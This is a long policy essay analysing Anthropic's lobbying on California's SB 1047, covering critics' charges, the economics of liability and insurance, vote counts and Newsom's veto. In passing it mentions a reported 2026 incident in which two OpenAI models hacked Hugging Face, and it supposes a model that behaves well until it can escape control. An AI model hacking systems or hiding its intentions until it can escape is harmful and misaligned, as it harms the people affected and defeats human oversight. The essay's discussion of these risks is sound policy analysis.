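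The other complaint was about timing. One commenter found it hard to reconcile Anthropic's warning that serious misuse might be possible within one to three years with its opposition to pre-harm enforcement and to an agency that would help the government understand what was going on. Another argued that if dangerous systems were that close, California needed to start immediately, because a new agency might take two or three years to set up.

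A third commenter tried to defend Anthropic by arguing that when a dangerous capability arrives is a separate question from how best to respond to it. The commenter suggested that Anthropic might have expected to have dangerous models within three years but thought that it could contain them and that small labs would still be behind. Or it might have expected other labs to catch up quickly, in which case only the military, the FBI and the intelligence agencies could cope, and a state office would add little. The commenter was "very unsure" about both ideas.

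In the August letter, Amodei warned of serious risks to the public in the near future, so he probably didn't expect labs to contain them. He also doubted that Congress would act in time, so he could hardly have been counting on Washington.

Anthropic gave the one-to-three-year forecast only in its August letter, when it thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In July it had said only that catastrophic capabilities were very likely "in the near future". Critics who contrasted the forecast with the July proposal were combining two letters. But Anthropic can't have changed its expectations much in four weeks, so this is only a small point in its favor.

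Samin drew a more damaging comparison with Amodei's July 2023 testimony to a Senate subcommittee. Amodei had recommended that the law require testing and auditing at regular points during training, including tests of "the capacity for autonomous systems to escape control", and require models to meet set standards before release. SB 1047 required less than he had recommended. When Anthropic wrote to the Assembly a year later, it cited this testimony to support its forecast but didn't mention that Amodei had called for mandatory tests.

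He may have had good reasons to change his mind. Between the testimony and the July letter, Anthropic had written the RSP and discovered how ambiguous it was in practice. Trying to follow a set of safety rules may well make a person less confident about imposing them on others. But Anthropic didn't give this explanation in either letter.

### A careful review from a reader who wasn't sure about the bill

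The LessWrong user who had weighed the whistleblower request considered the rest of Anthropic's July list just as seriously. The reviewer's main criticism was that ending most pre-harm enforcement would remove the bill's main way to prevent catastrophes, and some harms are hard to remedy afterward. But the reviewer added that pre-harm enforcement might also let the government impose unjustified costs, and thought it "extremely unclear" how often such enforcement would do any good. Much would depend on who ran the Frontier Model Division.

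The reviewer was also unsure that Anthropic's alternative would lead to better decisions. Under the liability amendment, courts would probably have to judge the quality of an SSP. The reviewer thought industry was less likely to gain control of the courts than of an agency, but considered it almost certain that no judge would be an expert in AI.

Anthropic had argued that companies couldn't describe every test in repeatable detail months in advance. The reviewer doubted this, arguing that a lab that would need a lot of extra work to write down a precise procedure probably couldn't carry it out reliably either. That is a good point about existing tests, but less convincing for tests that researchers will invent while the model is training. The August text allowed for these by letting labs record the repeatable details later.

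Several of the requests seemed harmless or even helpful to the reviewer, who was happy to lose the uniform pricing section, calling it "pork" for Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors. The reviewer also wanted to fix the catch-22 over outside testing and expected the perjury clause to make little difference in practice. The reviewer would have accepted deleting the know-your-customer rule if federal rules had the same effect and didn't depend on an executive order that the next president could revoke.

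Overall, the reviewer thought Anthropic hadn't asked for the changes one might expect from a company very worried about human extinction. Repeatable tests, broad whistleblower protection and the power to sue early all have drawbacks, but they make more sense if the aim is to prevent a disaster nobody can recover from. The reviewer added that SB 1047 itself seemed unclear about whether this was its aim.

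The reviewer was "pretty uncertain" whether the July bill would do more good than harm, and thought it would have much less effect, good or bad, if legislators adopted everything Anthropic wanted. The reviewer was worried enough about AI to prefer the gamble on a new regulator, but without much enthusiasm. "Weakened" sounds like an accusation only to people who think the stronger bill was better. The reviewer agreed that Anthropic's changes would weaken the bill, but found it reasonable for the company to think that a powerful regulator might do harm.

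### Samin's charges and the replies

Samin published his essay on November 28, 2025, more than a year after the veto. He wrote that Anthropic had lobbied hard to water down SB 1047, had "attempted to kill it", and had behaved better than other AI companies only because of internal pressure. He attributed these claims to people he didn't name, and said he had seen supporting documents for some of the essay's unpublished information. Readers can check only the parts he based on public letters and press reports.

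Samin wrongly wrote that Anthropic opposed "any form of pre-harm enforcement whatsoever", including audits of whether companies followed their own SSPs. The changes Anthropic proposed in its July letter would have let the Attorney General sue a company for failing to implement its SSP, and Anthropic didn't ask legislators to remove the bill's audits. Samin also wrote that Anthropic opposed requiring companies to develop SSPs, but it had asked for that requirement. In the passage he quoted as proof, Anthropic objected to the state setting and enforcing standards for SSPs.

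A commenter called his three claims about the bill "complicated, false, and false". The commenter said the first was complicated because Anthropic had tried to replace a strong bill that couldn't pass with a weaker one that could, and Newsom had vetoed the result anyway. The commenter gave no evidence that the other two were false, though people bound by confidentiality may be unable to share any.

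Another participant, who had called the charges "basically unforgiveable" if true, was not satisfied. The participant asked whether strong support from one of about three major companies would really have done so little for the bill's chances, why Anthropic couldn't have said that the original bill was best even if it expected to lose, and how its leaders had become so confident that the bill wasn't viable. The participant accepted that there might be missing context, asked for a link to an explanation, and suggested that the commenter sign a statement that Anthropic's leaders had always done their best to increase regulation that would slow AI progress. On context, the commenter agreed that politics at this level requires expertise and a lot of specific knowledge, which may be true but gave the participant nothing to check.

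On the public evidence, "watered down" fairly describes what Anthropic asked for in July. Its defender conceded that the alternative was weaker, and the company hasn't disowned the position. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had "plagued" the previous year's effort.

There is much less evidence that Anthropic "attempted to kill" the bill. The main public evidence is Tegmark's procedural accusation, which the calendar doesn't support. Anthropic told the legislature in writing which changes would win its support, and then told the governor that the amended bill was probably worth having. Scott Alexander's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a history from the supporters' side, accuses Anthropic only of having "dithered". Supporters would have had good reason to mention sabotage if they knew of any. In his shortform posts, Samin himself makes the milder charge that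 Anthropic "for the most part" didn't support the bill.

The claim about internal pressure rests entirely on his unnamed sources.

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected more to the essay's method than to any single fact. He agreed that Anthropic had done "various shady things" and that someone should collect the evidence. But he thought Samin was trying to lower trust in the company instead of working out what was going on there, and that readers couldn't easily tell evidence from inference. He would have preferred fewer, well-supported claims, measured against a clear standard of how a company ought to behave. He disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares and that he was friends with people Samin had criticized elsewhere.

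When Samin asked for specific examples, Ngo gave several and discussed one in detail, the claim that Anthropic had become about as focused on commercial products as OpenAI. His objection also applies to the pages on SB 1047, where Samin mixes accurate quotations with mistaken readings of the July letter and anonymous accusations. The quotations are still accurate, however. Another reader replied to Ngo that Anthropic had violated its own explicit statements, and that Samin's intentions were irrelevant to that.

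Hatfield-Dodds, who worked at Anthropic, wrote that he had a lot of non-public information that pointed to very different conclusions from Samin's. He agreed with some of the essay's underlying facts, but said that several of its claims came from people he knew had lied about Anthropic before, and that many more interpreted events unfairly. Samin invited him to correct any errors, in private if necessary. Another reader complained that Hatfield-Dodds was in effect asking people to defer to his judgment. Readers must also take Samin's anonymous sources on trust, and outsiders have no way to tell whose account to believe.

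## Whether liability after the fact can prevent a catastrophe

In July 2024, Anthropic proposed that SB 1047 rely mainly on liability after a catastrophe. Critics replied that the worst catastrophes would cost more than any company could pay, so the threat of liability wouldn't prevent them.

### How the threat of a lawsuit produces care

Negligence law makes a company pay for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand turned this test into a formula. Under the formula, owners must take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the chance of that harm.

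Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion of damage, and a $2 million test would remove the risk. The expected damage is $10 million, so under Hand's formula a developer that skipped the test would be negligent. A developer that foresees this will run the test to save money, even if no regulator knows the test exists. Anthropic had this in mind in July when it wrote that companies with "skin in the game" would adopt the practices most likely to prevent catastrophes.

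Economists can prove that liability leads companies to take the right amount of care, but only under ideal conditions. As Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, companies must be rational and fully informed, and the courts must work as the law intends. Companies must also be able to pay the damages they owe. Lawyers call a defendant who can't pay "judgment-proof". *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper about AI legal advice, summarizes the economist Steven Shavell's point that such parties disregard any liability beyond their assets.

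### A $5 billion company and a $400 billion catastrophe

A LessWrong commenter applied this problem to Anthropic's July letter. The commenter argued that liability would give a developer with $5 billion the right incentive to avoid $1 billion of damage, but not a $400 billion catastrophe, because the developer couldn't pay for it. The commenter didn't consider $400 billion especially large, since it was about 1 percent of the stock market's value.

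The table assumes a 1 percent chance of each event and a court that always finds the developer liable. The last three rows apply the same arithmetic to Anthropic's finances in late 2026 and to a larger disaster.

| Damage | Most the developer can lose | Expected loss to society | Developer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| $400 billion | $5 billion | $4 billion | $50 million |
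| $400 billion | $119.5 billion | $4 billion | $1.2 billion |
| $400 billion | $1.3 trillion | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| $10 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $100 billion | $13 billion |

In the second row, society would gain from spending up to $4 billion to remove the risk, while a developer that cared only about money would spend at most $50 million, an eightieth as much. A precaution that costs $200 million and halves the risk would save the public $2 billion in expected damage. Hand's formula requires that precaution, but the developer would rather skip it and risk bankruptcy.

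The developer also has no financial reason to make a large disaster smaller. If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening, cutting its damage from $400 billion to $40 billion is worth $3.6 billion to the public but nothing to the developer, which goes bankrupt either way. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who studies AI liability, made this point in Noema about an AI system that kills a million people.

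The real incentive would probably be even weaker. Under Anthropic's proposal, victims would have had to show that a shortcoming in the developer's safety and security protocol materially contributed to the disaster. If they had an even chance of proving this, the developer's expected loss would fall to $25 million.

### The same arithmetic in 2026

The leading developers are now worth far more than $5 billion. When Trout studied their finances in 2025, he asked which could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, while many startups would go bankrupt. He valued Anthropic at about $60 billion and thought that it and OpenAI might be able to raise the money if their investors didn't panic.

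Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, put its value at $1.3 trillion at the close. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put it briefly above $2 trillion that day. The figures probably differ because they count the shares differently. On either figure, Anthropic is worth more than the $400 billion catastrophe would cost, so the gap between its expected loss and society's disappears.

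Anthropic doesn't hold its market value in cash, however. The share sale and a private placement raised about $119.5 billion before expenses, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company had lost $104 billion in nine months, much of it from a one-off charge. To pay victims $400 billion, Anthropic would have to raise most of the money from investors just after its model had caused a catastrophe, when its shares would be worth much less.

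That matters more for compensating victims than for preventing the harm. Shareholders in a $1.3 trillion company lose a fortune if it fails, whether or not the victims collect anything. The judgment-proof argument is therefore much weaker for Anthropic in 2026 than for the $5 billion developer in the example. It still applies to smaller labs and to larger disasters. American agencies have valued a life at roughly $10 million when weighing safety rules. At that rate, a million deaths would cost $10 trillion, about eight times Anthropic's whole value.

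Trout had earlier argued that a shortage of money was the main problem, but he came to doubt it, which he said surprised him. He thought other pressures mattered at least as much: the race for market share, overconfident founders, and safety research that helps competitors who didn't pay for it. He guessed that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents.

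This is only his guess, but it raises a different objection to Anthropic's proposal. If a company's leaders think coming second in the race would ruin them, they may accept a small chance of being ruined by a lawsuit to avoid coming second. Making them richer wouldn't change that, though a rule that slowed every competitor at once might.

### Compulsory insurance

Another LessWrong commenter thought that requiring developers to buy insurance for a very large sum would work better than relying on their own assets. A developer would pay for the risk every year in its premium, and could lower the premium by being more careful. Insurers can also inspect a company, demand precautions and refuse to cover it. Anthropic didn't include an insurance requirement in its July amendments, but raised insurance regulation as an option in August.

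The commenter's two conditions were that insurers price the risk accurately, including the effect of precautions, and that some catastrophes be small enough for the insurer to survive. Neither condition is certain to hold. Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to calculate premiums from. The largest total coverage Trout found for any company was about $20 billion. Added to the developer's own $5 billion, that much coverage would raise the expected payout in the example from $50 million to $250 million, only a sixteenth of the expected damage.

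Trout wrote that existing insurance policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, which make up much of what SB 1047 called critical harm. According to Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, Anthropic told investors before its share sale that its policies might not provide "sufficient coverage" and that there might be no single insurer with the capacity to provide it. Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company's insurance did not fully cover even its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

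Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks that requiring developers to carry insurance only for catastrophes could still make them more careful. The mandate would encourage the major developers to form a specialized insurer, ideally one that they own together. Joint owners would have a reason to watch one another, because they would all lose money if one of them caused a catastrophe. He would bar a developer from using an insurer that it owns alone, since the developer would still carry all the risk.

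Other proposals look for money outside the insurance industry:

- AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) recommends catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens.
- A scheme published by Lawfare would make all frontier labs jointly liable for damage beyond what one of them could pay.
- CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* suggests a federal backstop like the one for nuclear power, in which public support sits behind private cover.

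The first two would give more people a reason to care whether a lab is safe. A federal backstop would help victims more than it would help prevention, because a company that expects the government to pay has less reason to fear liability. None of them would work unless someone could tell a careful lab from a careless one.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters so large that nobody could compensate the victims. He proposes making developers pay punitive damages when a smaller, related accident occurs, based on how much worse it could have been.

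Suppose a model helps someone carry out a crude attack that causes $100 million of damage. A court finds that releasing the model also created a 1 percent chance of a $400 billion catastrophe, which didn't happen. It orders the developer to pay $100 million for the attack and $4 billion for the risk. A company with $5 billion can pay that, and if it had foreseen the bill, it would have had reason to spend much more than $50 million on prevention.

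This works only if dangerous conduct reliably causes a smaller accident first. If it does so half the time, the court must award $8 billion in damages to create the same incentive, which is more than the company has. If it does so one time in ten, the figure is $40 billion. If no smaller accident comes first, the court has no earlier case in which to award damages.

Courts would also have to quantify the risk of a disaster that never happened. One commenter on Weil's idea asked who would decide the probabilities, and how, with billions of dollars at stake. The U.S. Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times compensatory damages, and in this example they are 40 times as large. The Court has also let judges consider harm that was likely but didn't occur, so the limit may not rule out such an award. But California couldn't change the limit by statute, because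 it comes from the federal Constitution.

In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledged that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents that get them sued without making a catastrophe much less likely. He would therefore give heavy weight to how closely the two risks are linked. A lab that blocked every crude attack but did not reduce the catastrophic risk should gain little from doing so. To judge that link, the court would again need to know a great deal about the technology.

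He also wants strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if nobody can prove it was careless. American law already treats blasting with dynamite this way. Victims wouldn't have to identify a precaution the lab should have taken, which is hard when nobody knows what works. But when a developer can't pay for all the harm, strict liability can give it less reason to take precautions than negligence does. Suppose a developer has $5 billion and can halve the 1 percent risk with a $40 million precaution. Under negligence, it owes nothing if it takes every reasonable precaution, so this one could save it $50 million in expected liability. Under strict liability, it would still be liable for the remaining risk, so the precaution would save it only $25 million, less than its cost.

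Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could hurt the people it should protect if it raises their insurance costs by more than the added safety is worth to them.

Weil is among the strongest believers in governing AI through liability. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he rejected three other scholars' view that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until regulators take over. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes a framework that combines strict liability, insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks. Anthropic's July proposal had none of these, so someone could agree with Weil that liability should come first and still think the proposal was too weak.

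### Licensed private regulators

When the August letter mentioned private regulators, it linked to *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a paper by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark. *Regulatory Markets* argues that governments struggle to turn laws into technical requirements for AI, and that leaving the job to industry lets private companies make public decisions. It proposes that the government set the goals and license private companies as regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators, which could write rules, monitor compliance and punish violations.

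Competition should reward regulators that find cheaper or better methods. It could also reward leniency, since developers choose which regulator to hire. In an earlier version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), the government decides how far regulators must achieve the public goals, so they don't compete on that. The government must therefore be able to check whether each regulator reaches the required level.

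Checking is easiest for harms that happen often. Hadfield and Clark give the example of a limit on how many fraudulent transactions a system approves, which an auditor can count. Catastrophes are too rare to check this way. If a poor regulator leaves a 1 percent chance of disaster every year, it has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without one. A regulator that cuts the annual risk to 0.1 percent has about a 99 percent chance. After ten years without a disaster, the government could hardly use their records to tell the two regulators apart, and would have to judge their methods instead.

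It would need an office with technical staff to do that, and Anthropic had asked California to remove the one proposed in the bill. A regulator with only a handful of frontier labs as customers might also hesitate to offend any of them. Hadfield and Clark accept that their model won't suit every circumstance. For catastrophic risks, its main advantage over liability is that someone outside the lab could demand changes before anyone was hurt.

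### Harm that leaves no one to sue

An AI catastrophe could kill everyone, or leave no working courts. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. After such a catastrophe, nobody would file a claim, regardless of how much the company could pay in damages.

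A developer's leaders would die in the catastrophe too, so they have a reason to be careful regardless of the law. But they may underestimate the danger, or believe that a competitor will take the same risk if they don't.

Trout agrees that no commercial insurer could cover human extinction. He expects efforts to prevent smaller catastrophes to also reduce the risk of extinction where the causes are the same. That seems plausible for biological weapons, since a lab that stops its models from helping with one pathogen will probably make others harder to produce. It is more doubtful for loss of control, because a model that behaved well until it could escape might never cause the smaller accidents that lead to lawsuits.

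Trout has suggested that the government charge developers premiums in advance for disasters that no private insurer can cover, which would in effect tax them for the risk they create. An official would have to estimate each lab's risk to set its premium, and could easily be wrong. But any law that addresses this kind of harm requires someone to judge the risk beforehand, and Anthropic's July proposal left most of that judgment to the labs.

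### How much the July bill's penalties would have added

The commenter with the $400 billion example concluded that the law must make developers pay for merely creating a risk, as nuclear plants pay penalties for unsafe practices that harm nobody. SB 1047's July text did this, but its fines were small. For a $200 million training run, the maximum first fine was $20 million. Even if the state caught every violation, that fine would have raised the developer's expected loss only from $50 million to $70 million, against $4 billion of expected damage. The fines would have mattered more as training costs rose, since the first fine for a $5 billion run could have reached $500 million.

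A court order doesn't depend on what a company can pay. Based on the numbers above, the early injunctions available under the August text could have been more useful than a $20 million fine, if the state had noticed the problem and the judge had agreed.

### Would the state's guidance have been any good?

All this depends on someone in government being able to recognize a bad plan, which Anthropic doubted. The LessWrong commenter who thought a 20 to 40 percent chance of good guidance might be enough didn't do the full calculation. If *p* is the chance of good guidance, *G* its benefit and *H* the harm from poor guidance, the office is worth having when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*. The benefit of good guidance must therefore be more than four times the harm from poor guidance if the chance is 20 percent, and more than one and a half times if it is 40 percent.

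Suppose good guidance would cut the chance of the $400 billion catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, an expected benefit of $1 billion, while poor guidance would waste $250 million of the labs' money. The office then breaks even if its guidance has a 20 percent chance of being good, and is clearly worthwhile at 40 percent.

Accounting for Anthropic's worry about lock-in changes the result. If poor guidance kept labs using bad tests and raised the chance of catastrophe to 1.1 percent, it would add $400 million of expected damage. With a 20 percent chance of giving good guidance, the office would do much more harm than good. With a 40 percent chance, its expected benefit of $400 million would barely exceed its expected cost of $390 million. The commenter's estimate is reasonable if poor guidance is useless but too optimistic if it is dangerous.

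These inputs are made up, as are everyone else's. The commenter thought the quality of the guidance would depend mostly on whom the office hired, and saw this as a reason to work on hiring.

### Courts and agencies

Under Anthropic's alternative, a court would still have judged the labs' plans, but after a catastrophe. A court would also have had the final say under the July bill. The two versions differed in when the court would look at the plan and in whether a state office would have advised on it first.

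A court judging a company's safety plan after a disaster has an easier question to answer than an agency reviewing the plan beforehand, which must think of everything that might go wrong. The court knows what happened, can order the company to hand over its records, and can ask expert witnesses whether a particular test would have caught the problem. But people who know the outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, so a jury might punish a company for missing a danger that no expert had foreseen.

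Courts can also hold an industry to a higher standard than its own. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand's court found tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tugs didn't carry them. This partly answers the fear that labs would all write weak plans and then cite each other's plans as proof of reasonable care.

Courts would learn too slowly. A major case can take years, and developers need to know what counts as enough care before they start training their next models. An agency can inspect several labs every year, compare them and correct its own advice. But the industry can influence an agency more easily than a court, because the agency deals constantly with the same few companies and its staff may hope to work for them. Hadfield and Clark doubt that statutes, regulations or court decisions alone can control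 AI adequately, so their criticism applies to both versions of the bill.

Courts can judge better after a harm has happened, so relying on them is reasonable for routine harms. But an imperfect judgment beforehand is more useful when the harm would be a catastrophe that the company couldn't pay for or that nobody would survive.

### What evidence would settle it

The commenter with the $400 billion example thought liability could lead labs to be careful if several catastrophes costing more than $500 million, but less than a developer can pay, came well before a much larger one, but not if AI went quickly from no catastrophes to enormous ones. In July 2026, two OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, which is some evidence that smaller incidents come first. The hack doesn't show that fear of lawsuits would have prevented it, or that the next failure will be small.

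Insurance would provide a more direct test. If insurers cover catastrophic AI risks and charge careful labs noticeably less, and labs change their practices to get the lower price, financial incentives can do much of what Anthropic hoped. If insurers refuse to offer the coverage, or only ask labs to fill in a checklist, the case for a regulator becomes stronger. Anthropic's own spending is another test. If labs were careless because they had too few assets to lose, Anthropic, with more than a trillion dollars to lose, should now spend much more on preventing rare disasters than it did in 2024, even after allowing for its growth and its more dangerous models.

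Researchers could also test officials' judgment without waiting for a disaster. Labs have published safety plans since 2023, and some of their weaknesses have since become apparent. Government evaluators and judges advised by experts could each rate the original plans without knowing what happened next. If neither group did much better than chance, Anthropic would have been right to distrust early rules, and relying on courts would be no safer than relying on agencies.

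## Whether the concessions made the bill likelier to become law

Another defense of Anthropic, made by the commenter who answered Samin's charges, is that the company tried to replace a strong bill that couldn't pass with a weaker one that could. This argument doesn't depend on whether liability works. On this view, even people who preferred the July text should be glad of the August amendments.

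Whether the amendments were worth making depends on how much they weakened the bill and how much they improved its chances of becoming law. Suppose the July text, if enacted, would have prevented twice as much harm as the August text. If the July text had a 5 percent chance of becoming law, the August text needed more than a 10 percent chance to prevent more harm in expectation.

### The votes in May and August

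The Senate first voted on the bill two months before Anthropic's July letter. The table's vote counts come from the California Legislature's record. LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) adds that seven senators did not vote in May.

| Vote | For | Against | Not voting | Needed to pass | Needed to override a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, May 21 | 32 | 1 | 7 | 21 | 27 |
| Assembly, August 28 | 48 | 16 | 15 | 41 | 54 |
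| Senate, August 29 | 30 | 9 | 1 | 21 | 27 |

Other published counts differ from the official record. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gives the Assembly vote as 41–9, probably an early tally, because 41 is the minimum for passage and members can add their votes later the same day. Scott Alexander's counts on Astral Codex Ten, 49–15 in the Assembly and 29–9 in the Senate, each differ slightly from the record.

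Votes against the bill in the Senate rose from one to nine, but votes for it fell by only two. Most of the added opposition matches a drop in the number of senators who didn't vote.

The campaign against the bill had barely begun in May, so the smaller margin doesn't show that the amendments failed. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the U.S. House of Representatives, wrote to Wiener on August 7 that she had not expected the bill to move quickly and felt obliged to step in now that it had (House Science Committee Democrats 2024). OpenAI sent its letter two weeks later. The amendments may have won the bill votes while the campaign took away more. To measure the amendments' effect, one would need to know how the July text would have done in late August, but neither house voted on it then.

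The July text could probably have passed the legislature. It had already cleared two Assembly committees with only one vote against it. It was most likely to fail in the Appropriations Committee, which could have kept it on the suspense file but voted 11–3 to release it. The amended bill then passed the Assembly with 48 votes, seven more than it needed, so the amendments decided the result only if at least eight of those supporters would have refused to vote for the July text.

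Supporters were more worried about the governor. The day after the amendments, Garrison Lovely wrote in *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, published on his site Obsolete, that supporters had watered down the bill because they feared a veto. The legislature had not overridden a veto since 1979. The Senate's 30 votes for the bill would have been enough to override Newsom, but the Assembly's 48 were six short.

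The defenders' claim therefore has to be about Newsom. They are probably right that the stronger bill would have failed, since he vetoed the weaker one and would almost certainly have vetoed the stronger one too. It is much harder to establish that the weaker bill could have become law, because he vetoed it.

### Who changed their minds after August 15

The amendments won over a few people. Samuel Hammond, a fellow at a centrist think tank who had opposed the bill, now called it "very reasonable", Obsolete reported. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said the changes further addressed his two main concerns. Anthropic had also warmed to the bill. Elon Musk endorsed it on August 26, but he had long worried about AI and may have done so without the amendments.

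None of these people had much influence over a Democratic governor, and the politicians who did stayed opposed. Eight California Democrats in Congress, including Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, wrote to Newsom against the bill on August 15, before the committee had acted. Four days later Lofgren and Eshoo wrote to Assembly speaker Robert Rivas about the amended bill. In that letter, also published by the House Science Committee Democrats, they said Wiener had made "great improvements", particularly the new public reporting requirements, but they still wanted the Assembly to reject the bill. They thought that the science of AI safety was too undeveloped to support such a restrictive law, that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models, and that Congress should handle the issue.

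Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" within days of the amendments, as Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) reported. She repeated the criticism on KQED after the bill had passed. Some of her critics thought she wanted to hurt Wiener, who might run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. If so, no amendment would have changed her position, but Pelosi said her opposition had "nothing to do with elections".

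Business groups didn't change their position either. On August 22, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto without mentioning the amendments. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), which seven other groups signed, acknowledged that supporters had made changes "in good faith" but objected that the bill still regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. The California Chamber of Commerce's *CA SB 1047 Veto Request Coalition* (2024), a September 6 letter from 14 business groups, said the amendments touched only "the edges of the bill" and gave the perjury clause as an example.

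Accepting the rest of Anthropic's requests would not have satisfied these opponents. It would have removed one complaint, since Anthropic had asked legislators to delete the know-your-customer rule, which the California Chamber called "industry-killing." But the business groups objected mainly to holding developers responsible for what other people did with their models, and Anthropic had called that responsibility the core of its own proposal. Narrowing the whistleblower protections, as Anthropic requested, might even have increased opposition in Congress, since Lofgren and Eshoo said they supported those protections.

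### Newsom's stated reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill selected models. It covered only the largest and most expensive ones, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system made critical decisions, handled sensitive data or operated in a high-risk setting. Finally, he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and he didn't think SB 1047 met that standard.

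None of these objections concerned a provision that Anthropic had contested. The company had asked for changes to some thresholds, but its own proposal, like the bill, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, whatever people used them for. Newsom mentioned the new board and the duties of computing providers only when summarizing the bill. He did not criticize the penalties, injunctions, audits or whistleblower rules.

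Newsom's third reason is the closest to Anthropic's position. He wrote that ways of addressing catastrophic risk were "rapidly evolving" and that "adaptability is critical". Anthropic had similarly argued in July that AI safety was too young a science for detailed rules.

In other passages of his veto message, Newsom wanted more than Anthropic did. He wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and called for "proactive guardrails" and enforceable consequences. If he meant this, the amendments had moved the bill away from what he wanted, because they removed most fines for violations that had not yet caused harm.

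The concessions may have helped even though the veto message doesn't mention them. By September the bill no longer contained a new division, a perjury clause or fines for harmless violations, so Newsom had no reason to criticize them. He might have raised more objections to the July text.

Parts of Newsom's veto message resemble earlier letters from the bill's opponents. Lofgren told Wiener on August 7 that she favored rules to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom used exactly those words to describe the work of the federal AI Safety Institute. The California Chamber had complained that tying the rules to a model's size made the bill "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow", and Newsom in effect made the same complaint three weeks later. He may have reached these views independently. If his office did borrow from Lofgren's letter, the arguments it used predated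 the amendments, which didn't address them. He didn't adopt all of her position. When she praised the veto in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she repeated that this was a federal matter, while Newsom had written that a California-only approach "may well be warranted".

Senator Scott Wiener complained that Governor Newsom was arguing both that the bill didn't go far enough and that it went too far. His office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, adds that he would have welcomed this input "when there was time to make changes to the bill". If that is accurate, Wiener and Anthropic spent the summer negotiating over provisions without knowing what the governor would object to. Wiener's account is the best public evidence that the amendments were not part of a deal with Newsom,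 though Wiener was not a neutral witness and a governor's office has its own reasons to keep quiet about pending bills.

### Donors, taxes and the presidency

Many supporters of the bill didn't believe Newsom's veto message. Alexander doubted that anyone really opposed SB 1047 because it exempted small models. The California Chamber had made that argument, though its members would hardly have welcomed rules for small models. One of Alexander's sources suggested, more charitably, that Newsom wanted to regulate the companies that use AI rather than those that train it. Alexander replied that regulating users wouldn't stop a terrorist group from retraining a model for an attack, because terrorists wouldn't comply with California's rules.

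Alexander's own explanation was that rich opponents of the bill had more influence over Newsom than its supporters did. He singled out Ron Conway, a technology investor who was one of the governor's closest allies and biggest donors. When Newsom faced a recall election in 2021, Conway gave $200,000 to the campaign to keep him in office and helped organize other technology figures behind it. Alexander wrote that Conway "apparently lobbied against the bill", and admitted that he didn't fully understand why Conway cared so much. Alexander's unnamed sources had just lost the fight over the bill, so his history is better evidence of what they believed than of what Newsom was thinking.

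News reports confirm some of the connections. Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) named Conway, Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan among the investors who fought the bill, and reported that opponents had hired lobbying firms with principals who had ties to Newsom. Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* said Andreessen's firm had hired one such lobbyist, Jason Kinney, a confidant of the governor. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reported that Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state in the first half of 2024, though this spending also covered dozens of other policies.

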